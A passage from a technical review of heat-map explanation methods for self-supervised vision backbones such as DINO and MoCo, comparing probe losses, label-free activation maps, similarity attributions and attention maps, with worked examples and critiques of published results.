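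Binary cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a map that highlights only the object, though. The probe can also lower a logit through its bias, which has no location and so doesn't appear in the map. If most boats in the training photographs are on water, water remains good evidence for "boat" under either loss.

### Results on ResNet-50

Gairola and colleagues froze each pre-trained backbone, trained one linear probe with softmax cross-entropy and another with binary cross-entropy, and then applied the same heat-map methods to both. The self-supervised ResNet-50 backbones came from DINO, BYOL and MoCo v2 (the predecessor of MoCo v3). DINO and BYOL train without negative examples.

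With LRP, the grid pointing score rose from 52% to 92% for DINO, from 50% to 80% for MoCo v2, and from 48% to 66% for BYOL. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 points for DINO and MoCo v2 and by 0.8 points for BYOL. The LRP maps also became more concentrated on a few regions.

According to the paper's abstract, how the classification layer is trained matters much more than the pre-training scheme. The LRP scores support this only in part. With softmax probes, the three backbones score within 4 points of each other, so the loss matters more than the choice of backbone. With binary probes, they are 26 points apart, so comparing them with softmax probes alone would miss most of the difference.

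The study also includes B-cos networks, which Böhle and others designed to be easier to explain. An ordinary layer computes w·a from its input a and weights w. A B-cos layer computes

|cos(a, w)|^(B−1) · (w·a)

so the output shrinks when the input and the weights point in different directions. With B = 2 and w = (1,0), the input (4,0) gives 4, as it would in an ordinary layer. The input (3,4) gives 1.8 instead of 3, because the cosine is 0.6. This puts pressure on the network during training to align its weights with the patterns that matter. For any one image, a single matrix can summarise the whole network, and the B-cos explanation shows what each pixel contributes when that matrix multiplies the image.

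The loss has a large effect on these networks too. On a B-cos ResNet-50 pre-trained with labels, changing the loss raised the grid score of the B-cos explanation from 15% to 87%. Supervised backbones therefore have the problem as well, but it is harder to avoid with self-supervised ones because they always need a probe to produce class scores.

### The exception of Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM did not follow the pattern on ordinary self-supervised ResNet-50 backbones. Gairola and colleagues report consistent Grad-CAM gains only on B-cos networks, and even there one figure shows no gain for DINO. They explain this with an earlier finding that Grad-CAM can highlight the background in self-supervised models, possibly because of how these models learn.

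The probe influences Grad-CAM, which here is the class activation map without its negative values, so any change to the probe's weights w_c can change it. With binary probes, the measured Grad-CAM maps became more concentrated for DINO and more diffuse for MoCo v2 and BYOL.

The supervised results fit the paper's explanation. On an ordinary ResNet-50 pre-trained with labels, binary cross-entropy raised Grad-CAM's grid score from 16% to 42%. The results for Score-CAM, which weights the same kind of feature maps without gradients, fit the explanation less well. Its score improved on all three self-supervised backbones, from 44.2% to 55.9% for DINO and by about 2 points for the other two, so their feature maps must contain usable information about where the objects are.

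If Grad-CAM highlights the background here, the heat map may also be correct, because the probe may rely on background features, as the "boat" probe in the earlier example relied on the water.

### Results on vision transformers

Gairola and colleagues applied three heat-map methods to base-size transformers with 16-by-16-pixel patches. Chefer's method combines attention matrices with the gradients of a class score. ViT-CX masks parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all layers. The table gives ImageNet accuracy and grid pointing results, with the softmax probe before each arrow and the binary probe after it. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

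| Pre-training | Accuracy | Chefer's method | ViT-CX | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.2% → 77.6% | 31% → 43% | +5.3 | +4.8 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3% → 75.1% | 48% → 52% | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| With labels | 73.2% → 72.8% | 34% → 50% | +0.7 | +0.4 |

The gains are smaller than on ResNet-50 with LRP, and here the backbone can matter more than the loss. With Chefer's method and softmax probes, MoCo v3 scores 17 points higher than DINO, while changing the loss adds 12 points for DINO and 4 for MoCo v3.

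The order reverses in the energy pointing game, which uses single photographs instead of grids. For objects whose box covers less than a quarter of the image, Chefer's method with softmax probes scores 40.2% on DINO and 34.2% on MoCo v3. So the DINO maps are better at locating a single object but worse at separating several classes. The binary loss adds only 1.5 points for DINO and 2.3 for MoCo v3. Such small gains would be expected if the loss mainly removes positive scores from objects of other classes, since most of these photographs contain few such objects.

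The gains for rollout are puzzling. Plain rollout uses only the attention matrices, which are all inside the frozen backbone, so changing the probe should not change the map. According to the documentation of PyHealth, a software library for medical AI, its rollout function accepts a target class but ignores it. A different selection of test images would not explain the higher grid scores either, because maps that ignore the class average 25% on any images, provided that the tester scores all four classes.

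The rollout results therefore seem to come from a variant that does use the class score, but the paper cites only the original method. The names are easy to confuse because Chefer's method also ends with a rollout step, according to a description of its code on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of research software. In the energy pointing results for rollout on DINO, the paper also wrongly lists a fall from 76.8% to 76.5% as a gain of 0.3. Until someone clarifies which variant produced these figures, they are weak evidence that the probe affects rollout.

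This question does not arise for the B-cos transformers, because the B-cos explanation is computed through the probe. On a small B-cos transformer pre-trained with DINO, the grid score rose from 47% to 80%.

### Probes with more than one layer

A linear probe can only separate classes using a weighted sum of features, and self-supervised training doesn't aim to make classes separable in this way. When two classes share many features, the map for one also highlights the other. Gairola and colleagues therefore tried probes with two and three layers, which can respond to combinations of features.

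On ResNet-50 backbones, ordinary multi-layer probes raised accuracy but in several cases lowered the grid score. Probes made of B-cos layers raised both in most cases, even on ordinary backbones. The paper's proposed explanation is that B-cos layers are under pressure to align with their inputs, which makes the probe rely less on background. On a base-size B-cos transformer pre-trained with DINO, a three-layer B-cos probe raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.7% and the localisation score from 80.3% to 83.4%.

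On the COCO and VOC datasets, whose photographs often contain several kinds of object, both types of multi-layer probe improved classification. They also improved the energy pointing score for most heat-map methods, though the results for Grad-CAM were again inconsistent.

A better map from a larger probe is harder to interpret as evidence about the backbone. The forum post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues that the more a probe can compute, the less its success reveals about the original model and the more it reveals about the probe. With a linear probe, the LRP map is a fixed mixture of the backbone's feature maps. A three-layer probe can change the mixture from image to image and respond to a combination, such as fur together with a collar, that no single backbone feature represents. A larger probe is fine for explaining a system that will use the backbone and probe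 together, but a linear probe is safer for comparing backbones.

### Does better localisation mean greater faithfulness?

Gairola and colleagues also ran a pixel-deletion test. They rate a map higher if the prediction stays more stable, which makes sense when the test deletes the least important pixels first. For DINO with LRP or B-cos explanations, the binary probes gave more stable predictions as well as better localisation.

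Among the other methods, only LRP gave consistently more stable predictions in the deletion test with binary probes on ordinary ResNet-50 backbones. The rest gave mixed results. On B-cos backbones, binary probes improved stability more regularly, but Grad-CAM was an exception. Its predictions were more stable with softmax probes, although binary probes had mostly improved its localisation scores on the grid test.

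The deletion curves also depend on the probes, since each curve records the output of its own probe. A binary probe's output might change less as pixels are deleted, whatever the order. To separate this effect from that of the maps, one could delete pixels in random order for each probe and measure how much each map improves on that baseline. The equivalent probes allow a cleaner test because their probabilities agree on every image, including partly deleted ones. Any difference between their deletion curves for the probability must therefore come from the maps.

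## Activation maps that need no class label

Some methods do without a probe, so a probe cannot shape the map. Eigen-CAM, LaFAM and the Tucker saliency map combine the last feature maps of a convolutional network by a fixed rule and need no target, such as a class or a second image. Other methods use the similarity of two images as the target.

### Three rules for combining feature maps

Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, look for the combination of features that dominates the image:

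1. Run the image through the network once and store the last feature maps.
2. Write them as a matrix F with one row per location and one column per feature map. For ResNet-50, F has 49 rows and 2,048 columns.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition F = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are directions in feature space, and the singular values in Σ measure how much of F each direction accounts for.
4. Give location i the score v₁·f_i, where v₁ is the direction with the largest singular value.

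In the two-location example, the rows of F are (4,0) and (0,2). The singular values are 4 and 2, v₁ is (1,0), and the map is (4,0).

LaFAM (label-free activation map; Karjauv and Albayrak, 2024) is simpler. It averages all the feature maps at each location, rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges it to the size of the image. In the example, averaging gives (2,1).

The Tucker saliency map comes from Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models*. It keeps the features as a three-dimensional array of channels, height and width:

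1. Apply a Tucker decomposition, which factors the array into a core array and one matrix of singular vectors for each dimension.
2. Take the first singular vector for the channels as the weights w.
3. Give location i the score |w·f_i|, and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1.

A multivector version adds the maps for the other singular vectors, each weighted by its singular value:

M(i) = |v₁·f_i| + (σ₂/σ₁)|v₂·f_i| + …

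In the example this gives (4,0) + 0.5·(0,2) = (4,1). The same formula works with Eigen-CAM's vectors.

Bouayed and colleagues argue that Eigen-CAM finds worse singular vectors because it flattens height and width into one dimension. The algebra doesn't seem to support this. The usual algorithm for a Tucker decomposition gets its channel vectors from the same flattened matrix, and the refinement they use changes these vectors only if it truncates the height and width matrices. The paper describes those matrices as square, so neither is truncated and w should equal v₁ up to sign. The absolute value can't explain much either on a network that ends in a ReLU. The features are never negative, so the entries of v₁ all have the same sign and the absolute value only removes an arbitrary minus sign.

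The large differences in their results may therefore come from a detail of the software, possibly whether it centres the feature maps. Principal component analysis normally subtracts each feature map's mean first, but Eigen-CAM's published equations omit this step. In the example, centring changes the map from (4,0) to either (2.2, −2.2) or (−2.2, 2.2), and the arbitrary sign of v₁ determines which location has the higher value.

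### Results on self-supervised networks

Muhammad and Yeasin tested Eigen-CAM only on networks trained with labels. On VGG-16, its localisation error on ImageNet was 47.7%, against 56.5% for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-101, the original class activation map did better, with an error of 48.3% against 55.3% for Eigen-CAM. These figures aren't fully comparable, because Muhammad and Yeasin scored Eigen-CAM on every image and the other methods only on images the network classified correctly.

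Karjauv and Albayrak tested LaFAM on two self-supervised ResNet-50 backbones, SimCLR and SwAV. They compared it with RELAX, which hid random parts of each image with 2,048 masks, while LaFAM needed only one forward pass. On 11,294 ImageNet images, each with outlined objects of only one class, LaFAM scored 92.1% on the pointing game with SimCLR and 89.9% with SwAV, compared with 88.3% and 85.5% for RELAX. The share of the map's score inside the object was also about 7 points higher with LaFAM for both backbones.

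These numbers show that LaFAM finds objects better than RELAX. They are weak evidence of which map is more faithful, because five of the six measures compare the map with the object's outline and the sixth measures how concentrated the map is.

Bouayed and colleagues did test what the model computes. They multiplied each image by its map, so that only the highlighted regions stayed visible, and measured how much the embedding changed. They also measured the average drop, the percentage by which a pre-trained classifier's confidence fell on the masked image. The table gives the average drop on 50,000 ImageNet images (lower is better), then the map's overlap with outlined objects in the VOC dataset (higher is better), both as percentages.

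| Backbone | Eigen-CAM | Tucker | Multivector Eigen-CAM | Multivector Tucker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 38.4 / 23.1 | 21.0 / 28.8 | 19.2 / 27.8 | 16.4 / 33.6 |
| SwAV | 31.9 / 26.4 | 14.6 / 40.0 | 16.4 / 37.5 | 13.9 / 41.3 |
| Barlow Twins | 41.7 / 21.1 | 21.4 / 27.9 | 19.0 / 32.4 | 16.6 / 36.2 |
| VICRegL, ResNet-50 | 42.2 / 21.3 | 20.3 / 28.5 | 18.1 / 33.2 | 16.3 / 35.4 |
| VICRegL, ConvNeXt | 40.7 / 22.7 | 17.4 / 36.7 | 17.1 / 26.6 | 17.9 / 37.0 |

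The change in MoCo v2's embedding also halved, from 0.25 with Eigen-CAM to 0.12 with the multivector Tucker map (squared error, in thousandths). But both masking tests favour large maps. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image untouched, so the embedding doesn't change and the average drop is zero. According to the paper, the Tucker maps highlight more of the image than Eigen-CAM does, and neither test corrects for that. The overlap scores also improved, and they do penalise maps that extend beyond the object, but overlap is again a measure of localisation.

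Bouayed and colleagues report that the Tucker map improves on Eigen-CAM by about 50% on all metrics. For MoCo v2, the average drop fell by 45%, but the overlap rose by only 25%. The Tucker map takes about 2.5 times as long to compute.

### What a map without a target can explain

*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) calls Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM heuristics without solid theoretical backing. But for a backbone that ends in average pooling, Eigen-CAM is the class activation map of an imaginary class whose weights are v₁, and LaFAM is the map of an imaginary class that weights all features equally. Both maps are exact for those classes, but they are not classes a user asked about, and Eigen-CAM's class changes from image to image.

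LaFAM's map can reasonably be read as an explanation of the embedding, showing how much each location shifts it. Removing the features at location i just before the averaging shifts the embedding by f_i/N. On ResNet-50 none of these features is negative, so the size of the shift, summed over all entries of the embedding, is proportional to LaFAM's score for that location before rescaling.

A classifier, however, responds only to some directions of movement. In the example, a class with weights (0,1) has the class activation map (0,2). Eigen-CAM gives (4,0), so it highlights only the first location, although the class score comes entirely from the second. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) states that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction. Adding a probe does not change this, because a map without a target is the same for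 every classifier on the backbone, including an untrained one.

The map can change even when the classification does not. Suppose an engineer multiplies the second feature map by 5 and divides the probe's weights for that map by 5. All logits and class activation maps stay the same. But Eigen-CAM's map changes from (4,0) to (0,10), and LaFAM's from (2,1) to (2,5), so both now peak at the second location instead of the first.

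Muhammad and Yeasin count Eigen-CAM's independence from the predicted class as a strength. When they altered photographs very slightly so that VGG-16 predicted the wrong class, Eigen-CAM's maps stayed almost identical, while Grad-CAM's changed. This stability is useful for locating the object, but a user can't learn from two almost identical maps why the prediction changed. In another photograph, which VGG-16 labelled "dogsled" with "collie" in second place, Eigen-CAM highlighted the collie, so its map didn't explain the network's answer there either.

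Maps without a target are more useful for examining the backbone, such as checking whether it responds strongly to a watermark before anyone has trained a probe. Even then, a dark region is weak evidence that later classifiers will ignore that part of the image. Comparisons between backbones also need care. Bouayed and colleagues report that self-supervised models highlighted the crowd behind a gymnast, whereas supervised models highlighted only the gymnast and the balance beam. They suggest that contrastive training makes the background useful for telling images apart. That is plausible, but elsewhere in the paper they say the supervised model's map highlights the crowd too.

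### Splitting a similarity by location

With average pooling, the dot product of the first image's embedding z and the second's, u, splits by location just as a logit does:

z·u = (f₁·u + … + f_N·u)/N

Suppose two locations have feature vectors (4,0) and (0,2). When compared with u = (1,0), they contribute 2 and 0 to the similarity, so the first location accounts for all of it. With u = (0,1), they contribute 0 and 1, so the second location accounts for all of it. Eigen-CAM would show the first location in both cases.

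Stylianou used this split on a network that recognises hotel rooms and found that it gave two rooms from different hotels a high similarity score because of the light fixtures on the headboards. The method also works with max pooling if each feature's maximum is assigned to the location that produced it. Adding up the maps from comparing an image with every other image of its class gives a kind of class activation map without a probe, although choosing those images requires labels. FAM also uses vectors instead of class logits. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, lists it as a method for representation models.

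Since u is an average, the similarity also splits into terms, one for each pair of locations across the two images. *GPEX, A Framework For Interpreting Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) derives this form, which has 49 × 49 = 2,401 terms for two ResNet-50 images. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduces BiLRP, which traces a dot product back to pairs of input features. In one pair of images, eyes, nose and ears accounted for most of the similarity. In a cluttered scene, the network failed to match two cats, and many of the feature pairs lowered the similarity score.

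Most image search uses the cosine, which divides the dot product by the lengths of z and u. The terms keep their proportions, but they no longer show what happens when a location disappears. With u = (1,0), the cosine is 0.89 and all of it comes from the first location. Removing the second location's features changes the embedding from (2,1) to (2,0), and the cosine rises to 1. The second location's share was zero, yet it was holding the similarity down. Grad-CAM on the cosine registers this, with scores of 0.18 and −0.18 before it sets the negative one to zero. (These scores always add up to zero, because making the whole embedding longer doesn't change the cosine.)

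### Projection heads and class tokens

Contrastive training usually compares the outputs of a projection head, a few layers added on top of the backbone and discarded after training. A purely linear head W preserves the exact split of the similarity across locations, because the similarity of Wz to a vector p is z·(Wᵀp), so Wᵀp replaces u. Most heads contain a ReLU, which makes the split inexact.

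A unit in the head might compute max(0, z₁ − z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the two entries of the embedding. For the embedding (2,1), its output is 1. Removing the first location's features lowers the output to 0, and removing the second's raises it to 2. The two effects are therefore 1 and −1, which add up to 0 rather than to the output of 1. Each location's effect depends on what the other contributes, so a map can't assign each location a fixed share of the output.

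A user can still split the similarity between the backbone's own outputs, which is the right thing to explain for an image search that uses those outputs. But this split doesn't explain what the training rewarded. Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022) object in *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* that it misses the model's insensitivity to changes such as colour shifts, which they attribute to the projection head.

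An embedding read from the class token, as in MoCo v3 and DINO, can't be split exactly by location, even without a projection head. The skip connection adds the token's previous value, which belongs to no location. The softmax also makes each attention weight depend on all tokens, and the feed-forward network isn't linear. Averaging the final patch tokens instead would allow an exact split.

### Pairwise activation maps

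Sammani and colleagues designed Interaction-CAM for similarities that don't split. It works in four steps:

1. Reduce each feature map to one number in each image, for example by averaging.
2. Multiply the two numbers for each feature k. The product j_k is high only if the feature is strong in both images.
3. Compute the gradient of the similarity with respect to both sets of feature maps. Take the inner product of feature k's gradient map in one image with every gradient map in the other, and keep the largest value, g_k.
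4. Weight feature map k by j_k·g_k, set negative weights to zero, and add up the weighted maps.

This rule differs from the exact answer where one exists. If the second embedding is (1,1), the exact terms for the two locations are 2 and 1. Interaction-CAM without step 3 multiplies (2,1) by (1,1) to get weights of 2 and 1, which produce the map (8,2). The first location looks four times as important as the second, rather than twice as important, because a strong feature counts once in its own map and again in its weight.

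Sammani and colleagues ran insertion tests on 2,000 ImageNet images, altering one image of each pair and leaving the other whole. On a SimCLRv2 ResNet-50, the scores hardly differed, with 0.631 for Stylianou's split, 0.627 for the best version of Interaction-CAM and 0.623 for Grad-CAM on the similarity. On MoCo v3's transformer, the split scored 0.627, below Interaction-CAM at 0.683 and Grad-CAM at 0.690, as expected for a class-token embedding. A simpler method, covering one square of the image at a time and recording the fall in similarity, did better than all three, with 0.714. Deletion tests ranked the methods in the same order on MoCo v3. The split did best on average drop, but that kind of test favours large maps.

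They refused to score the maps by localisation because, they argue, a similarity model doesn't need to find the whole object and its maps rarely cover it. In their examples, SimCLRv2 matched two views of a tricycle mainly by the road, and a tiger cat with a tiger by the stripes. In 50 pairs of images with different objects but a common texture, they attributed the similarity to texture in 64% of cases. This figure depends on their own reading of the maps, and a highlighted patch of fur could stand for stripes, colour or the animal. Roberts and colleagues address that ambiguity by extracting concepts automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks embeddings into a few active parts. They can then measure which concepts drive the similarity in a single pair or across a whole cluster of images.

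### Training a model on its own maps

*CASTing Your Model* (Selvaraju, Desai and colleagues, 2021), whose lead author also led the work on Grad-CAM, uses similarity maps to change a model. The model is the original MoCo, trained on COCO's photographs of everyday scenes. As in MoCo v3, the query and the key come from two crops of one image. The researchers blacked out everything in the key crop except the salient objects, which a separate program had found without labels. They then applied Grad-CAM to the dot product between the query and the masked key. The map is supposed to show which parts of the query crop match the objects in the key crop.

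The maps often highlighted the background. In one example, MoCo used the grass to match two views of a dog. In another, it relied partly on the sky to match a tower, even though the key had been masked to show the tower on a black background. The model may not treat such an unusual input like an ordinary photograph. Across COCO's validation images, the maps' overlap with the salient regions averaged only 0.24.

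Their training method, CAST, makes two changes. It chooses crops that each contain at least a fifth of the salient area, and it adds an attention loss to MoCo's usual one:

L = L_contrastive + λ(1 − cos(G, M))

Here G is the Grad-CAM map, M marks the salient regions in the query, and λ is 3. The second term falls as the map moves onto the objects. After training, the average overlap was 0.41. With the new crops alone it stayed at 0.24.

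The rise to 0.41 can't show by itself that the model relies less on the background, because CAST trained the model to produce such maps. The Backgrounds Challenge is a more independent test. It pastes objects from nine ImageNet classes onto other backgrounds and measures the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen backbone:

| Test images | MoCo | New crops only | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 72.6% | 74.8% | 77.3% |
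| Object on a background from another class (the next in order) | 26.9% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| Object on black | 30.4% | 33.7% | 43.3% |
| Object removed | 24.0% | 22.7% | 23.7% |

CAST made the features more useful for recognising objects, and the attention loss accounts for most of the gain on black backgrounds. CAST also raised average precision in object detection on VOC from 47.5 to 54.2, slightly higher than with a backbone pre-trained on ImageNet with labels.

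The link between the maps and the model's behaviour is weaker than the paper suggests. With a misleading background, the new crops alone brought 7.3 of the 10.6 points gained, without changing the overlap of the maps. With the object removed, CAST was only 0.3 points less accurate than MoCo, which suggests that most of the background information was still in the embedding, though Selvaraju and colleagues read the fall as confirmation that the model had learned fewer background correlations.

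## Attention maps of the class token in DINO and MoCo v3

A raw attention map can be made without a probe or a second image. The best-known ones come from DINO and often trace the outline of a dog or a bird, although the training data contained no outlines. MoCo v3's maps overlap objects about as well. The quality of the outline depends partly on how the user processes the attention weights.

### Making the DINO picture

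The pictures in Caron and colleagues take four steps:

1. Run the image through the frozen backbone and store the attention weights of the last layer.
2. In each head, take the weights from the class token's query to the patches. Leave out the weight from the class token to itself.
3. Arrange the weights in a grid and enlarge it to the size of the image. This gives one map per head.
4. To turn a map into a mask, sort the patches by weight and keep the highest until together they hold 60% of the attention. Black out the rest.

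The famous DINO attention maps look sharp because they are computed on a fine grid of patches. Caron and colleagues used 8-by-8-pixel patches and enlarged the images to 480 by 480 pixels, which gives 3,600 patches (60 by 60) instead of the usual 196.

Step 2 removes information about how much attention the class token gives to itself. If it gives itself half, the patches share the other half. Once the software scales the map to its maximum, the picture looks the same as if the patches had received all the attention.

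Each head gives the same map whichever class the user wants to explain, because the calculation doesn't use a class. Yet according to the caption of the paper's opening figure, the maps show "class-specific features".

### Choosing a head and a threshold

Caron and colleagues show the attention maps of several heads of one model in different colours. The heads pick out different objects or parts, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes, so averaging such heads can change the result a great deal.

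Suppose an image has four patches, with a dog in the first and a ball in the fourth. One head has attention weights of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and another has (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7). With a 60% threshold, the first head's mask contains only the dog and the second's contains only the ball. Averaging the two heads gives (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4), and the resulting mask contains both. The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the mask and the labelled object by the total area they cover. If only the dog has a label, the first head's mask scores 100%, the second's scores 0% and the mask from the averaged weights scores 50%.

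The overlap also depends on the threshold, which is the share of attention kept. Suppose a head spreads its attention over eight patches with weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Keeping 60% of the attention takes three patches, and keeping 80% takes five. If the object covers the two brightest patches, raising the threshold from 60% to 80% lowers the overlap from 67% to 40%. If it covers the five brightest, the overlap rises from 60% to 100%. With the same attention weights, a higher threshold therefore favours larger objects.

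A mask also hides attention by design. With a 60% threshold, up to 40% of the attention to patches lies in the blacked-out area, so a mask can show only a boat even when almost 40% of the class token's attention to patches is on the water.

### The 2021 overlap experiment

Caron and colleagues measured the overlap between attention maps and labelled objects in the validation images of PASCAL VOC12. They compared a transformer with random weights, one trained with labels and one trained with DINO. For the small transformer with 16-pixel patches, the Jaccard similarities were 22.0%, 27.3% and 45.9%, respectively. With 8-pixel patches they were 21.8%, 23.7% and 44.7%, so smaller patches did not increase the overlap.

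The random network scored about as well as an arbitrary mask would. A mask that covers a random 60% of the image has an expected overlap (intersection over union) of roughly 21% with an object that fills a quarter of it. The network trained with labels did only slightly better, and DINO did far better than both.

According to the caption, the illustrated masks come from the best head of each model and the table scores "these masks", so the table probably uses the best head too. The caption doesn't state how Caron and colleagues chose that head. They may have picked one head for the whole dataset or the best head for each image. Choosing per image would give higher scores, because the labels would help choose every mask. A user without labelled outlines can't pick the best head in either way and would probably get a lower overlap. The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute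 scores, since all the models presumably had the same advantage.

The threshold is also unclear. The main text gives 60%, but the appendix reports the same three scores for the 16-pixel model with a threshold of 80%. Two different thresholds are very unlikely to produce three identical scores, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

The appendix adds three other self-supervised methods, all with the same small transformer. The table lists each method's overlap and the ImageNet accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's embeddings.

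| Training | Overlap with objects | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 27.3% | 79.8% |
| DINO | 45.9% | 74.5% |
| MoCo v2 | 46.3% | 64.4% |
| SwAV | 46.8% | 66.3% |
| BYOL | 47.8% | 66.6% |

DINO has the lowest overlap of the four self-supervised methods, though the differences are small. Good outlines are therefore not unique to DINO, as Caron and colleagues point out. They also do not indicate how well an embedding separates classes, since the two most accurate networks have the two lowest overlaps. Similarly, when DINO was trained without the small crops, the overlap hardly changed, at 45.1%, but nearest-neighbour accuracy fell from 72.7% to 67.9% in runs of equal length.

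A network with poor attention maps can still encode where objects are. In another experiment, Caron and colleagues used the final patch tokens to follow objects through videos, matching each patch to similar patches in earlier frames. With 8-pixel patches, the network trained with labels scored 66.0 and DINO scored 69.9 on a scale that averages region overlap and contour accuracy. The supervised network's patch tokens therefore contained nearly as much usable information about location as DINO's, although its attention maps overlapped objects only about half as well.

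### MoCo v3 and DINO layer by layer

The 2021 experiment included MoCo v2 but not MoCo v3. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared six base-size transformers: MoCo v3, trained by contrastive learning; DINO, by self-distillation; MAE and BEiT, by reconstructing hidden parts of images; one model trained with class labels; and CLIP, trained with captions. They kept 60% of the attention, as Caron and colleagues had, and measured its overlap with outlined objects in 5,294 images from PartImageNet and 5,000 from COCO. They reported the best head in each layer.

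MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT produced maps with overlap comparable to DINO's. In all six networks, the overlap levelled off at around layers 3 to 6 of 12, so the outline also appears before the last layer, which is used by convention. In the networks trained with class labels or captions, the overlap then dropped around the middle layers, where the attention maps turned into a few bright patches that recurred across heads and layers. Walmer and colleagues suggest that scene parsing is complete by these layers, which compute the final prediction. The results on the two datasets were very similar.

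Walmer and colleagues also replaced the class token's map with an average of the patch tokens' maps. The overlap was again comparable, and for the last layer of CLIP it was much higher. Outlining the object is therefore not unique to the class token.

MAE's training loss doesn't use the class token, yet the token's attention maps still outline objects, which makes it harder to treat such outlines as explanations. A nearest-neighbour classifier on MAE's class token reached only 45.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.6% for MoCo v3 and 76.1% for DINO. The class token can evidently attend to an object without representing well what the object is.

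Selecting the best head also matters in this study. When Walmer and colleagues displayed the first head of the last layer instead, the maps of DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE still tended to match the main object, but BEiT's did not. The small MoCo v3 model has 12 heads per layer and the small DINO model has 6, so MoCo v3's best head comes from twice as many candidates.

The position of objects in photographs can raise the scores too. Averaged over 5,000 ImageNet images, the later attention maps of DINO and MoCo v3 are mostly blobs in the centre. Walmer and colleagues attribute this to photographers putting the main object in the middle. A fixed central blob would thus be a more demanding baseline than a network with random weights. If DINO's maps beat the blob by a wide margin, that margin would measure how well they follow the object in each image.

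### When every query gives the same map

The patch tokens' attention maps overlap objects about as well as the class token's, and in the later layers they may be nearly identical. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, compared MoCo v3 with SimMIM, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches. In their example, two patches in different parts of the image had almost identical attention maps in MoCo v3's later layers, and both maps showed the shape of the same object. In SimMIM, each patch attended mostly to its surroundings and to similar patches. Park and colleagues also report that the maps are nearly the same across MoCo v3's heads.

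They measured it with normalised mutual information, which shows how much the choice of query affects where the attention goes:

NMI = I(q, k) / √(H(q)·H(k))

Here q is a query patch picked uniformly at random, and k is a patch drawn according to q's attention weights. I is their mutual information, and H is the entropy of each. If two patches both have attention weights of (0.9, 0.1), knowing q gives no information about k, so the value is 0. If the first has (0.9, 0.1) and the second (0.1, 0.9), the value is 0.53. If each patch attends only to itself, the value is 1.

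On ImageNet validation images, MoCo v3's values in the later layers were well below SimMIM's. DINO's were also lower than those of the reconstruction methods. In a related result, *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) shows mathematically that contrastive training leads to collapsed, global attention patterns under certain assumptions about the data.

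One way to get such sameness is for all queries in a head to share a large common part. Write a query as q = m + d, where m is the common part and d is specific to the token. Its product with the key of patch i is

q·kᵢ = m·kᵢ + d·kᵢ

If the first term dominates, the attention weights depend almost entirely on the keys. The map then shows which patches receive high attention from all tokens, and gives little information about the class token's query in particular.

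If a patch of sky attends to a dog in the same way as the class token does, the class-token map is not evidence that the dog was selected for the summary of the image, although people often read it that way. The class token's last attention step may still average mostly dog patches, but the same step also adds mostly dog information to the sky patch's token.

Park and colleagues plotted the 196 patch tokens of an image before and after the last attention step of MoCo v3, and found that all the tokens had moved by nearly the same amount in the same direction. The step moved different images further apart but did little to separate the patches within an image. The class activation map of a probe on the average of the final patch tokens could therefore give the sky a positive score for "dog", because information about the dog has reached the sky's token.

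These results are in some tension with the pictures in Caron and colleagues, where different DINO heads highlight different objects and attention maps from different reference patches separate the objects in a scene. The measurements are relative, so DINO's attention can vary less than SimMIM's and still vary somewhat. The images also differ, since most ImageNet photographs have one main object, whereas the reference-patch pictures come from COCO, whose scenes often contain several. Attention maps may be less alike when there is more than one object to attend to. The mutual information also covers only patch queries, so extending the conclusion to the class token assumes that its attention behaves like theirs.

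### Patch similarities as an alternative

Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* that the class token is the wrong place to look for objects. Its attention maps often contain bright spots away from any object (spurious activations) and sometimes miss objects altogether. In large models, some of these spots are patches that the network uses to store information about the whole image. Their explanation is that DINO trains the class token to summarise everything that helps to match two crops of an image, including texture and context. If so, a bright spot on the background is an error when detecting objects but could correctly show what the class token collects.

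Their method, Object-DINO, compares patches with one another instead. In each head, it scales the patches' queries to length one and computes the dot product of every pair. A softmax turns each patch's row of products into weights. The method repeats this with the keys and values and averages the three resulting matrices. It then groups all the heads in the network into five clusters by how similar their matrices are, and keeps the cluster with the most heads from the last layer.

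Rawlekar and colleagues group attention heads into clusters and assume that the cluster with the most last-layer heads contains the object-centric heads. On 4,000 COCO images, that cluster seldom included 4 of the 12 last-layer heads, but it did include many heads from the three layers before. They conclude that some last-layer heads are not object-centric and that information about objects is spread over several layers. The clustering alone can't establish this, because it depends on their assumption about which cluster is object-centric.

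A test on object discovery gives independent support. TokenCut, an earlier method, builds a graph from the similarities between the patches' last-layer keys and cuts it into foreground and background. Rawlekar and colleagues replaced these similarities with similarities from their selected heads. The scores below are the percentage of images in which the predicted box had an intersection over union above 50% with a labelled object's box.

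| Backbone and method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, TokenCut | 16.2 | 18.3 | 11.9 |
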